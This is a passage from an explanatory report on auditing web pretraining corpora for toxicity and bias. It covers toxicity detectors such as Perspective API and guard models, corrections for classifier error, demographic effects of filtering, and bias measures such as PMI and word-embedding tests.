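The columns add up to slightly more than the totals, presumably because some pages contain more than one type of harm. Sexual content makes up over half of Common Crawl's toxic pages. Both filtered corpora have much less of it, but at least as much hate and misinformation. FineWeb has the most self-inflicted harm, a category that is mostly extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts.

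The topical pages make up 3.4% of Common Crawl, 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb. Filtering had removed many shopping pages and left a larger share of news, health and law pages, which often discuss harms. A detector that treats discussion as harm could flag up to 14.5% of FineWeb and 7.5% of Common Crawl, and an auditor would conclude that the filtered corpus was nearly twice as toxic as the raw one.

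GPT-4 Omni is too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the team trained a Longformer model, HarmFormer, on 253,000 pages that the prompt had labelled. On further pages, HarmFormer matched the prompt's toxic labels with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81. HateBERT scored 0.63 and 0.29 before the team retrained it on the same labels, and 0.85 and 0.78 afterwards. Doubling Longformer's limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens, so that it read more of each page, helped less, raising precision and recall by two points each. HateBERT's original scores were therefore low mainly because it had been trained to detect something different. All of these scores measure agreement with the prompt, so HarmFormer adds its own errors to the prompt's.

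### The 2021 audit of Common Crawl

An earlier audit got very different results for hate speech. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) sampled 1% of the files in Common Crawl's November/December 2020 snapshot, kept the 5.8 million pages in the right language, and checked them for hate speech in three ways. HateSonar, a simple classifier trained on web forums and Twitter, flagged 4.02% of pages. DELIMIT, a BERT model trained on social media, flagged 5.24%, and a word list from HateBase flagged 6.38%.

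The methods flagged similar shares of text but different kinds of content. The word list picked up racial slurs, and HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racial conspiracy theories. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that described violence against particular ethnic groups.

The word-list figure also depends on how many matches a page needs to be counted. Luccioni and Viviano required at least three, to limit false alarms. Requiring only one would have raised the share to 17.78%, and requiring ten would have lowered it to 1.16%. For sexual content, where they had only a word list, they reported that 2.36% of pages had at least one match. Requiring three would have cut this to 1.36%.

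Mendu and colleagues put toxic hate and violence at 0.2% of Common Crawl, 20 to 32 times lower than the 2021 figures. Any change in the web probably explains little of the gap. The definition explains part of it, because Mendu and colleagues excluded pages that only discuss hate, but adding those back raises the total only to 1.4%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from word lists and social media classifiers wrongly flagging ordinary web pages. GPT-4 Omni also missed some hate, but its recall for hate and violence was 0.61, far too high to account for a twentyfold difference.

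The two audits found similar rates of sexual content, 2.36% and 2.2%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2021 figure would have been much lower under the rule Luccioni and Viviano used for hate.

### Newer and multilingual corpora

Mendu and colleagues studied only English. Many classifiers for other languages also depend on English. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a standard Jigsaw task in which a classifier learns from labelled English comments and then classifies comments in Spanish, Italian, Turkish, French, Portuguese and Russian.

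Toxicity detectors are quickly expanding to more languages. Earlier detectors such as ETOX and MuTox reached 200, and *Omnilingual MT* (2026) introduces OmniTOX, a classifier that covers 1,600. Its makers built it to detect insults that translation systems add. They define toxicity as profanity or language that may incite hate, violence or abuse, so a count with OmniTOX would leave out much of what Mendu and colleagues call illegal or self-inflicted harm.

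Idahl and colleagues have released the largest public set of labels for newer corpora, covering over 3 billion documents in English and 14 other European languages, including 1.6 billion from FineWeb-2. Each record includes the five-level safety rating, so an auditor can count unsafe documents by language without running a model. But Idahl and colleagues warn that their test samples for individual languages may be too small to reveal differences in accuracy, so a higher count in Finnish than in German might reflect errors by the labelling model rather than a difference in the web text.

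### Correcting for classifier error

Auditors can correct a raw count if they know the classifier's recall and specificity. The flagged pages consist of toxic pages that the classifier caught and harmless pages that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for prevalence gives:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

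Suppose a classifier with a recall of 0.8 flags 3% of a corpus. The result depends heavily on its specificity:

| Specificity | Calculation | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.79 | 2.5% |
| 0.98 | 0.01 / 0.78 | 1.3% |
| 0.97 | 0 / 0.77 | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.97, false alarms alone would account for all the flags. If the formula gives a negative number, at least one of the inputs is wrong for that corpus. Recall affects the estimate less here. With specificity at 0.99, lowering recall from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the estimate only from 2.5% to 3.4%.

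The auditor therefore needs to know the specificity very precisely. Estimating a specificity of 0.98 to within half a percentage point requires reading about 3,000 harmless pages, which is done in few audits of toxic text. Even then, the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.9%. The same problem affects older figures. If HateSonar's specificity on web pages was 0.96, almost all of the 4.02% it flagged would be false alarms.

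Mendu and colleagues' results show why auditors can't assume that specificity measured on a test set will hold for random web pages. Up to 167 of their 491 test pages were toxic. With a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79, the prompt would have caught about 132 of these and wrongly flagged about 20 of the other 324, for a specificity of roughly 0.94. On random pages, that specificity would produce false alarms on about 6% of pages, but the prompt flagged only 4.1% of Common Crawl in total. Its specificity there must have been higher, at about 0.96 or more. This makes sense because the test set contained many near misses, such as news reports about hate crimes, which are less common among random pages.

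Common Crawl has a larger share of toxic pages than C4, but nobody knows how much larger. If recall is 0.79 and specificity is 0.99, the true toxic share would be 4.0% for Common Crawl and 1.4% for C4, a ratio of about three. If specificity is 0.98, the shares would be 2.7% and 0.1%, a ratio of more than twenty. Both estimates assume that the prompt makes errors at the same rate in the two corpora, which is doubtful because C4 has twice the share of topical pages.

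Precision carries over even less well from the test set to random pages, because it falls as toxic pages become rarer, and about a third of the test pages were toxic. Precision on the test set was 87%. If 2% of random pages are toxic and recall stays at 0.79, precision would fall to 62% with a specificity of 0.99, or 45% with a specificity of 0.98. An auditor who estimated prevalence by multiplying the flagged share by 0.87 would therefore overstate it.

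The recall figure has a similar weakness. GPT-4 Omni chose most of the candidate pages for the test set, so toxic pages that it missed had little chance of getting in. To estimate recall for the whole web, people would have to read a large random sample of the pages that the model had passed as harmless, because only a few of those would be toxic.

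## Testing the toxicity detector before trusting its count

A toxicity count depends on the detector's recall and specificity, which can change from one corpus to the next. Auditors therefore need to test the detector on the data they are auditing. They have people label a sample. They also compare error rates across groups, dialects and languages, run other detectors on the same text, and check whether the scores stay the same over time.

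Perspective API is the best-documented case of researchers relying on a detector without enough of these checks. Google's Jigsaw unit launched it in 2017 after working with the Wikimedia Foundation. It was free, covered 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023) that the team built it to help people moderate online discussions, and that developers of generative models later started using it for their own purposes.

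Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Of these, 83 tested it, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online debate, and 18 were critiques. The other 29 used it to filter pretraining data, though this category seems to include text for later stages of training too.

### Labelling a local sample

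To test a detector, the auditor draws a sample from the corpus and has people label each document without seeing the detector's score. The sample has to include unflagged documents, because any toxic documents the detector missed are among them.

The invented classifier from earlier flagged 10% of documents, and 40% of those were toxic. Suppose the auditor reads 500 unflagged documents and finds that 5 of them, or 1%, are toxic. The classifier has then caught toxic documents amounting to 4% of the corpus and missed about another 0.9%, so its recall is about 82%. But because the estimate of missed documents rests on only 5 toxic ones, the true recall could be from about 66% to 93%.

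The labels also have to match the question the audit asks. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Its annotators could label a comment toxic if it met either half of that definition, so the model was trained on a broader definition than the published one. The claim that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts disappeared from their feeds.

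Other researchers used the same toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility. Gervais and colleagues (2025) compared it with human labels for incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress. They tried every threshold, and the best F1 was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. A different threshold would not have helped, so the problem was the toxicity score itself.

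### What a score of 0.8 means

Perspective gives each text a score between 0 and 1, but for text from the web this score should not be read as the probability that the text is toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, and real web corpora have a very different mix.

Suppose a score of 0.8 did mean an 80% chance of toxicity in the balanced dataset, or odds of 4 to 1. In a corpus where 2% of documents are toxic, the odds before scoring are 2 to 98 instead of 1 to 1. The same score therefore gives odds of 8 to 98, or a chance of about 7.5%. Even a score of 0.95 would mean a chance of only 28%. An auditor who averages the scores over a corpus, or counts everything above 0.5, will not get the true prevalence of toxicity.

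Talas and Hutchings (2023) discovered that Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which the documentation did not mention. Anyone who submitted whole web pages was therefore measuring only the toxicity of the opening paragraphs. Mendu and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting pages into 500-character pieces.

### Errors by group, dialect and language

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition to fix it. Later researchers still found that Perspective overrated the toxicity of reclaimed slurs, LGBTQ content and African American English, and missed hate against marginalised groups.

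A simple way to look for such errors is to change one word in a sentence and compare the scores. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) did this with toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments. A sentence about a "Christian guy" pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68, and the same sentence about a "Muslim guy" scored 0.90. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier would flag only the second.

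Ghimire also ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English, and the average scores were 0.28 and 0.15. This is weaker evidence than the word swap, because another model had assigned the dialects and nobody checked whether the tweets were harmless. If one set contained more real insults, it should have scored higher. A better test would have people who know the dialect pick out harmless texts, and then compare the detector's specificity on each dialect.

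Small differences in specificity can greatly distort comparisons between dialects. Suppose that 2% of documents are toxic in both standard English and African American English, and that the detector's recall is 0.8 in both, but its specificity is 0.98 for standard English and 0.94 for African American English. The detector will flag 3.6% of the standard English documents and 7.5% of the African American English documents, so African American English will look about twice as toxic even though the true rates are equal.

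Scores are also hard to compare across languages. Nogara and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A threshold chosen for English would miss the Hindi word. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can measure these gaps but cannot explain them, because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were or what they had labelled.

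### Scores that change over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly without numbering each version, and told users it could not announce every change. RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings, came with Perspective scores from 2020 or before. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, scored the same text again in February 2023. They report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, but their counts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to harmless, and 232 changed the other way.

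An ordinary corpus might not show such a large drop. RealToxicityPrompts included 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale, so the top quarter was bound to include many that the old version had overrated. A new version with different errors would score many of those lower even if it was no more lenient overall. It would also score some of the other sentences higher, but very few prompts moved up into the toxic range, so Perspective probably had become more lenient. How much more lenient it became on random web text is unknown.

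The changes also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark for language models, scored each model's output only once, when it added the model. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models, OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd for toxicity. Its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but many other models had scores in between.

An auditor who compared counts from 2020 and 2023 could have reported that a dataset had become less toxic even though its text had not changed. Rescoring a fixed anchor set of texts at each audit would have exposed the error.

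Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, cites lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another one. After that date, nobody will be able to reproduce an old Perspective count. Hartmann and colleagues have published dated Perspective scores, collected between May and August 2026, for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare a new detector with the 2026 version of Perspective, but not to find out how the 2020 version would have scored the same text.

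### Filtering and auditing with the same tool

A developer who filters and then audits a corpus with the same detector will always get a good result. Suppose a corpus contains 20,000 toxic documents, and the developer deletes everything that scores above 0.4 on Perspective. Mendu and colleagues measured a recall of 0.51 at that threshold on their test pages. If recall is the same here, about 9,800 toxic documents will remain, and a second run of Perspective at the same threshold will find none of them.

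Hartmann and colleagues describe a longer version of this circle. Researchers used Perspective to filter training text, to label examples for new toxicity classifiers, and then to evaluate those classifiers and the language models. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of African American English, the filter removes harmless text in that dialect, and a new classifier learns to overrate it too. The classifier then scores well because Perspective has the same bias. The argument is convincing, but Hartmann and colleagues base it on a reading of the literature and have not measured how large the effect is.

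### The replacements

None of the obvious replacements solves all these problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's comment data, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers only seven languages and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone. OpenAI's free moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and the company can change the underlying model without renaming it.

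Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a definition of harm in the prompt, so auditors can write one that fits their question. But the results depend on the wording, which people often don't record. Mendu and colleagues found in tests that the same prompt can work well on one model and fail on another.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both fixed versions and a clear definition of what it measures. Auditors can fix the version themselves by downloading an open model, keeping that exact copy and publishing the prompt and threshold. They still need human labels to check whether the model measures what they want on their own data. Closed competitors may be no better than Perspective, whose faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it.

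### Seven detectors on the same sentences

Running several detectors on the same text is cheaper than labelling it, and quickly shows whether a result depends on the choice of tool. Stranisci and colleagues compared seven detectors on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned people's gender or regional origin. Four were pretraining filters: C4's blocklist, the HateBase word list, Dolma's fastText classifier and HateBERT. Three were guardrails: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge.

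Most of the filters and guardrails agreed poorly with one another. Among the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed most, with a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard's kappa was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. C4's blocklist, which ignores context, agreed with the guardrails more than any other filter did, with a kappa of 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. HateBase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT agreed only weakly with every guardrail.

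Some of this disagreement is easy to explain. Llama Guard is also meant to catch breaches of privacy and copyright, which made up 69% of its unsafe verdicts on sentences that no filter had flagged. HateBERT flagged only about one sentence in a thousand, so its kappa with a detector that flags a third of them could hardly be above zero. Low agreement means that an auditor cannot swap one detector for another and expect a similar count, but it does not show which detector is wrong. High agreement would not prove accuracy either, since detectors trained on similar labels can make the same mistakes.

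The detectors also treated groups differently. These are the percentages of sentences they flagged:

| Detector | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| HateBase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
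| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

One filter and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. The other three filters did not, and HateBase flagged transgender mentions less often because its list has few words about transgender people.

These rates do not apply to web text in general, because the researchers calculated them only on sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Selecting sentences this way can create a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and C4's blocklist flags 50 from each, or 5%. The other filters flag 50 more sentences about the first group but only 15 more about the second. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is then 50% for the first group (50 of 100) and 77% for the second (50 of 65).

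The description of the sample also doesn't quite fit the results. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77%, so some of those sentences must have had no flag. The higher rates for transgender mentions are a good reason to test for bias in a random sample, but not an estimate of how large the bias is.

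Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central America, and C4's blocklist flagged 99.3%. A few adult sites repeating the same advertisement could produce rates this high, so an auditor should read the sentences before concluding anything about the region.

### When the annotators disagree

Two students judged 500 of these sentences for Stranisci and colleagues. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged. The students decided whether they would remove each sentence by weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They could find a sentence offensive and still keep it, so these percentages are not false-alarm rates.

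Their reasons show why the task is hard. They wanted to keep 76 sentences because they gave practical information, including one about how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had flagged. They wanted to keep another 54 because they expressed political views. They disagreed about advertisements for sex work, marking 41 sentences for removal because the ads treated sex workers as objects, and 22 for keeping because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

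The students' 85% agreement was mostly on which sentences to keep. Given their kappa of 0.46, and assuming that each removed about the same number, roughly 120 sentences would have been removed by at least one student, and only about 45 of those by both. These sentences were harder than average, but an auditor could still get quite different error rates for a detector depending on which student's labels they used.

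More annotators would help, especially people from the groups the text describes. Hartmann and colleagues recommend publishing annotators' disagreements instead of averaging them. Auditors can then report a detector's error rate against each set of labels and show how much the rate depends on who labelled the text.

### What the errors remove

When developers use a detector as a filter, the documents it wrongly flags are lost from the training data. An early example is C4, which was filtered with a blocklist originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. They sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

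Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample the researchers read, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Several were about same-sex relationships or marriage.

Dodge and colleagues also used a model to estimate each document's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English was rare even before the filtering. It accounts for only 0.07% of the documents left in C4, which implies that the list removed about 185,000 out of 440,000. The dialect model was trained on tweets and might have associated swearing with African American English. That would exaggerate the difference, because the blocklist removes documents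 that contain swear words. The gap is so wide, though, that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured removals more directly. They found mentions of well-known people in five samples of Common Crawl, applied seven filters, and counted how many mentions each removed. Five of the filters screen for toxic text, and the other two are quality filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or OpenWebText. The researchers grouped people by gender and origin, with "post-colonial" covering people from formerly colonised countries and some ethnic minorities in the West, such as African Americans.

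| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
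| Quality filter (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |
| *Mentions before filtering* | *85,276* | *22,185* | *15,272* | *5,292* |

All five toxicity filters removed a larger share of the mentions of Western women than of Western men. Only HateBase removed a larger share for post-colonial women than for any other group. Perspective removed nearly equal shares from each group, but it removed very little at a threshold of 0.8. Some of the gap reflects what the sentences were about. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common before filtering.

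The quality filters removed far more than the toxicity filters, and they removed more mentions of men. Women account for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, 21.2% after C4's blocklist, and 24.7% after the OpenWebText quality filter. An auditor who examined only the toxicity filter would miss the larger change in the gender balance.

Quality filters are also poor at removing toxic text. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those the toxicity filters had flagged. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences therefore made up a slightly larger share of the text after filtering.

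C4's blocklist probably had a larger effect in practice than in this experiment, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed single sentences, whereas C4's makers deleted any document containing even one listed word. But the experiment covered only people with Wikidata entries, and the filters may affect mentions of other people differently.

### Ranking sources with an imperfect detector

An auditor who only wants to know which of two sources is more toxic can manage with a worse detector. If recall and specificity are the same for both sources, then

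difference in flagged share = difference in prevalence × (recall + specificity − 1)

If a detector has the same recall and specificity on every source, it will rank the sources by toxicity correctly, apart from sampling error, as long as the two figures add up to more than 1. For example, a poor detector might have a recall of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.95. If 2% of one source and 6% of another are toxic, it will flag 5.9% and 7.7%. Both percentages are too high, and the difference has shrunk from threefold to about 1.3-fold, but the second source still ranks as more toxic.

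A detector can rank two sources in the wrong order if it makes more false alarms on one of them. Suppose that 1% of a news site's pages and 3% of a forum's are toxic, and that recall is 0.8 on both. The news site often reports hate crimes, so the detector wrongly flags 5% of its harmless pages, compared with 1% of the forum's. It will flag 5.8% of the news site and 3.4% of the forum, because the four-point gap in false alarm rates outweighs the two-point gap in prevalence.

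Rankings are therefore most reliable between sources with the same language, similar dialects and topics, and documents of similar length, scored with the same version of the detector. Even then, the gap between sources has to be large for the ranking to be trusted. A detector could probably identify the most toxic of ten English-language forums, but Perspective scores would be of very little use for ranking German sites against Hindi ones.

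Comparisons over time depend on similar assumptions. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) describes a way to estimate how common toxic comments about the news were each week of 2022 on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Crowdworkers labelled comments from August 2021, and the researchers used those labels to interpret Perspective's scores for the later comments. This works only if something stayed the same between the two periods.

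An auditor can assume that a given score always means the same chance of toxicity, or that toxic and harmless comments each keep the same spread of scores. These assumptions conflict when prevalence changes. In the earlier example, a score of 0.8 meant a 7.5% chance of toxicity when 2% of documents were toxic. If prevalence rose to 10% and the spreads stayed the same, that score would mean a 31% chance.

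New human labels are the best way to check. With 500 documents from each source that people have labeled harmless, an auditor can easily detect a four-point difference in false alarm rates, like the one between the news site and the forum. Detecting a half-point difference would take many thousands of documents.

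## Measuring bias in text and labels

Auditors look for bias in text using measures ranging from word counts to association tests on word embeddings. These measures all use words as evidence about people, which works better for some groups than for others.

### Counting pronouns and identity terms

The simplest way to look for representation bias is to count the documents that contain a pronoun or an identity term, such as "Muslim" or "lesbian". This assumes that the word refers to a member of the group and that writers are equally likely to name every group.

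Meta counted pronouns in the English text used to train its 2023 language model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports "he" and its other forms in 50.73% of documents, "she" in 28.45% and "they" in 86.38%. These are probably percentages of the documents that contained any gendered pronoun, since only 75.23% of all documents did. Either way, documents with "he" outnumbered those with "she" by 1.8 to 1. Percentages in *ROBBIE* (2023) give a ratio of about 2.1 to 1 for Google's earlier PaLM model. In *ROBBIE*'s own counts of public datasets, "he" was also usually more common than "she".

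In Meta's counts of identity terms, by contrast, 50.0% of documents that used a term for gender or sex contained "female" and 39.1% contained "male". This is probably because people write "a female pilot" but call a man "a pilot". Similarly, the five most common terms for sexual orientation all referred to LGBTQ people. A high count can mean that writers treat a group as an exception.

Many identity terms have other meanings. Meta's researchers left "white", "black" and "straight" out of their rankings for this reason, but they seem to have kept them in the totals. They report that 6.67% of documents used a term for sexual orientation, yet the five terms they list could account for at most 30% of those documents. Much of the rest probably comes from phrases like "straight ahead". "Old" and "senior" inflated the counts of age terms in *ROBBIE* in the same way.

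Developers still publish such counts, but in less detail. NVIDIA (2026) describes a check on training data for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which it released in August 2026. The company took 3,000 samples from each dataset and found that 64% to 99% of them, depending on the dataset, did not explicitly mention age, gender or ethnicity. In two document collections, FinePDFs and EssentialWeb, "male" outnumbered "female", and "White" made up 43% to 44% of ethnicity mentions. This need not contradict Meta's result, because NVIDIA apparently used an embedder, a model that turns text into numbers, and "male" may therefore cover any reference to a man. NVIDIA also does not name Nemotron-CC, which supplied 9.1 trillion tokens of the pretraining data, among the datasets it checked.

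A sample of 3,000 is often too small to measure bias. In the finance data that NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16* describes, only 0.9% of examples mentioned gender, or about 27 of 3,000. If two-thirds of those mentioned men, the margin of error on that share would be 18 percentage points either way.

### Looking up named people

Auditors can avoid ambiguous terms by searching for named people. Stranisci and Hardmeier used software to find personal names in Common Crawl text, searched Wikipedia for each name, and discarded results whose titles were too different from the name. They then looked up the remaining people in a list of 10.8 million people from Wikidata, which included details such as gender and birthplace. This method assumes that the software has found the right person, but a page about a dentist called Michael Jordan could be counted as a mention of the basketball player.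 It also assumes that people with Wikidata entries are representative of everyone else.

Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, analysed 6.5 million entries and found that women made up 28.71% of the people with a stated gender. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, women received 21.5% of the mentions. This is less than half of what equal shares would give them, but three-quarters of what we would expect from Wikidata's make-up. The database's gender imbalance therefore probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it.

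Kronk found that Wikidata lists an ethnic group for only 1.2% of people and a sexual orientation for 0.23%. Editors rarely record that someone is heterosexual, so 75.5% of the recorded orientations were not heterosexual. Compared with a survey-based estimate of 12%, non-heterosexual people appear to be over-represented sixfold. If everyone without a recorded orientation is heterosexual, the non-heterosexual share drops to 0.15%, which makes them under-represented eightyfold. Linking names to Wikidata can therefore tell an auditor something about gender, but it is almost useless for measuring sexual orientation.

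### Co-occurrence and pointwise mutual information

To find association bias, auditors count how often a group appears together with an occupation, a crime word or some other term. The raw count is misleading because a group that people mention often will appear alongside almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed count with the one to expect if the group and the term were unrelated:

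PMI(i, t) = log₂ [ P(i, t) / (P(i) × P(t)) ]

P(i) is the share of documents that mention group *i*, P(t) is the share that contain term *t*, and P(i, t) is the share with both. A score of 0 means no association, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of the pair's actual frequency to its expected frequency.

Suppose that, among 1,000,000 documents, 100,000 mention a group and 2,000 contain the word "burglary". If the two were unrelated, a tenth of the burglary documents, or 200, would mention the group. If the auditor finds 400, the PMI is log₂(400/200), or 1 bit. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 30, so this association is real.

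A misspelling that appears in only two documents has an expected 0.2 joint mentions with the group. If one of the two documents mentions the group, the PMI is log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits, more than twice the score for "burglary". But there is a 19% probability of at least one such match by chance. If an auditor scored 10,000 terms this rare, about 1,900 would reach 2.3 bits or more by chance alone.

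Normalised PMI, which divides the score by −log₂ P(i, t), is a popular alternative. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison of bias metrics that recommended it. Normalising doesn't solve this problem, because the misspelling would still score 0.12 and "burglary" only 0.09. Auditors need to set a minimum count or calculate a margin of error.

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, show how to do the latter when comparing two groups. Subtracting one group's PMI from the other's leaves the logarithm of a simple ratio, which is how much more often the term appears near group A than near group B. In English Wikipedia, "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near words for women as near words for men. For a rare term, the 95% margin on the natural logarithm of this ratio is roughly

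±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of joint mentions. Suppose the two groups are equally common. With 400 and 200 joint mentions, the ratio is 2 and the true value is probably between 1.7 and 2.4. With 4 and 2, the ratio is again 2, but the range is 0.4 to 11. Even this is too narrow if many of the mentions are copies of one text.

PMI also doesn't measure how a text connects two words, so the connection may not be the one the auditor suspects. A report of an arson attack on a mosque adds to the association between "Muslim" and "arson", even though the Muslims in it are the victims. Auditors therefore have to read some of the matching passages before they call an association a stereotype.

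Different measures of bias can give opposite results on the same data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examined 2.1 million instructions and responses that the Allen Institute for AI used to refine OLMo 3 after pretraining. Female-coded words were 7.7% more common than male-coded ones. But when the researchers used a classifier to judge the gender of people in 15 occupations, most of the occupations came out mainly male.

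### Sentiment and word embeddings

Auditors can also measure whether the text around a group is positive or negative. *taz2024full* (2025) did this for a year of German newspaper articles and found average scores of −0.03 for people the articles called "she" and −0.02 for those called "he", almost no difference. The method assumes that the tone of a passage reflects an attitude towards the people in it, so a sympathetic article about refugees who drowned would score as negative. Gadhia and colleagues also used a classifier for "regard", which estimates how favourably a text portrays a person. They applied it to stories that models wrote, but auditors could run it on training data too.

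Association tests on word embeddings are the most complex of these measures. An embedding is a list of numbers for each word, which a program learns from the corpus so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The standard test, which *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) credits to Caliskan and colleagues (2017), compares four sets of words. An auditor might choose family words (X), career words (Y), female words (A) and male words (B). For each word *w* in X or Y, the auditor calculates

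s(w) = average similarity of w to A − average similarity of w to B

The effect size is the average of s over X minus its average over Y, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y. A large positive result means the family words are closer to the female words than the career words are.

Measuring bias with word embeddings assumes that closeness between embeddings reflects what the corpus contains, which is only partly true. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023) tested this in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* by randomly shuffling all the words in a corpus, which destroys any real association. Two common kinds of embedding still tended to show male bias in frequent words, and one of them showed female bias in rare words. Bias measured with pointwise mutual information (PMI) did not clearly depend on word frequency, though it leaned slightly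 male throughout.

For most audits, PMI with a margin of error is a better choice than embeddings. Embeddings can pick up a link between "nurse" and "woman" through words that both appear with, even if the two seldom share a sentence. But the auditor can't trace such a link back to particular documents, as is possible with PMI. Embeddings are also more complex, with little benefit in a test by Valentini and colleagues, who compared each measure with the share of women in US occupations. The correlations were 0.71 for both kinds of embedding and 0.69 for PMI.

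### Choosing a reference population

An accurate count can support opposite conclusions about bias, depending on the reference population. Suppose that 6% of the doctors in a corpus belong to a certain minority. The numbers in this example are invented, but auditors often have to choose between reference populations.

| Reference population | Minority's share | Verdict on the corpus |
|---|---|---|
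| National census | 10% | Under-represented |
| Practising doctors (the world as it is) | 4% | Over-represented |
| People who write for the web | 6% | Proportionate |
| Equal shares for five ethnic groups | 20% | Severely under-represented |

All four verdicts are correct. An auditor who wants a model to describe the medical profession accurately would compare the corpus with practising doctors, but a corpus that matches them also reproduces the effects of whatever kept members of the minority out of medicine. Comparing the corpus with web authors shows whether it mirrors the web, though nobody has a reliable census of web authors. Equal shares make sense if the aim is to have enough examples of each group. Which of these aims matters most is a value judgement that more data cannot settle.

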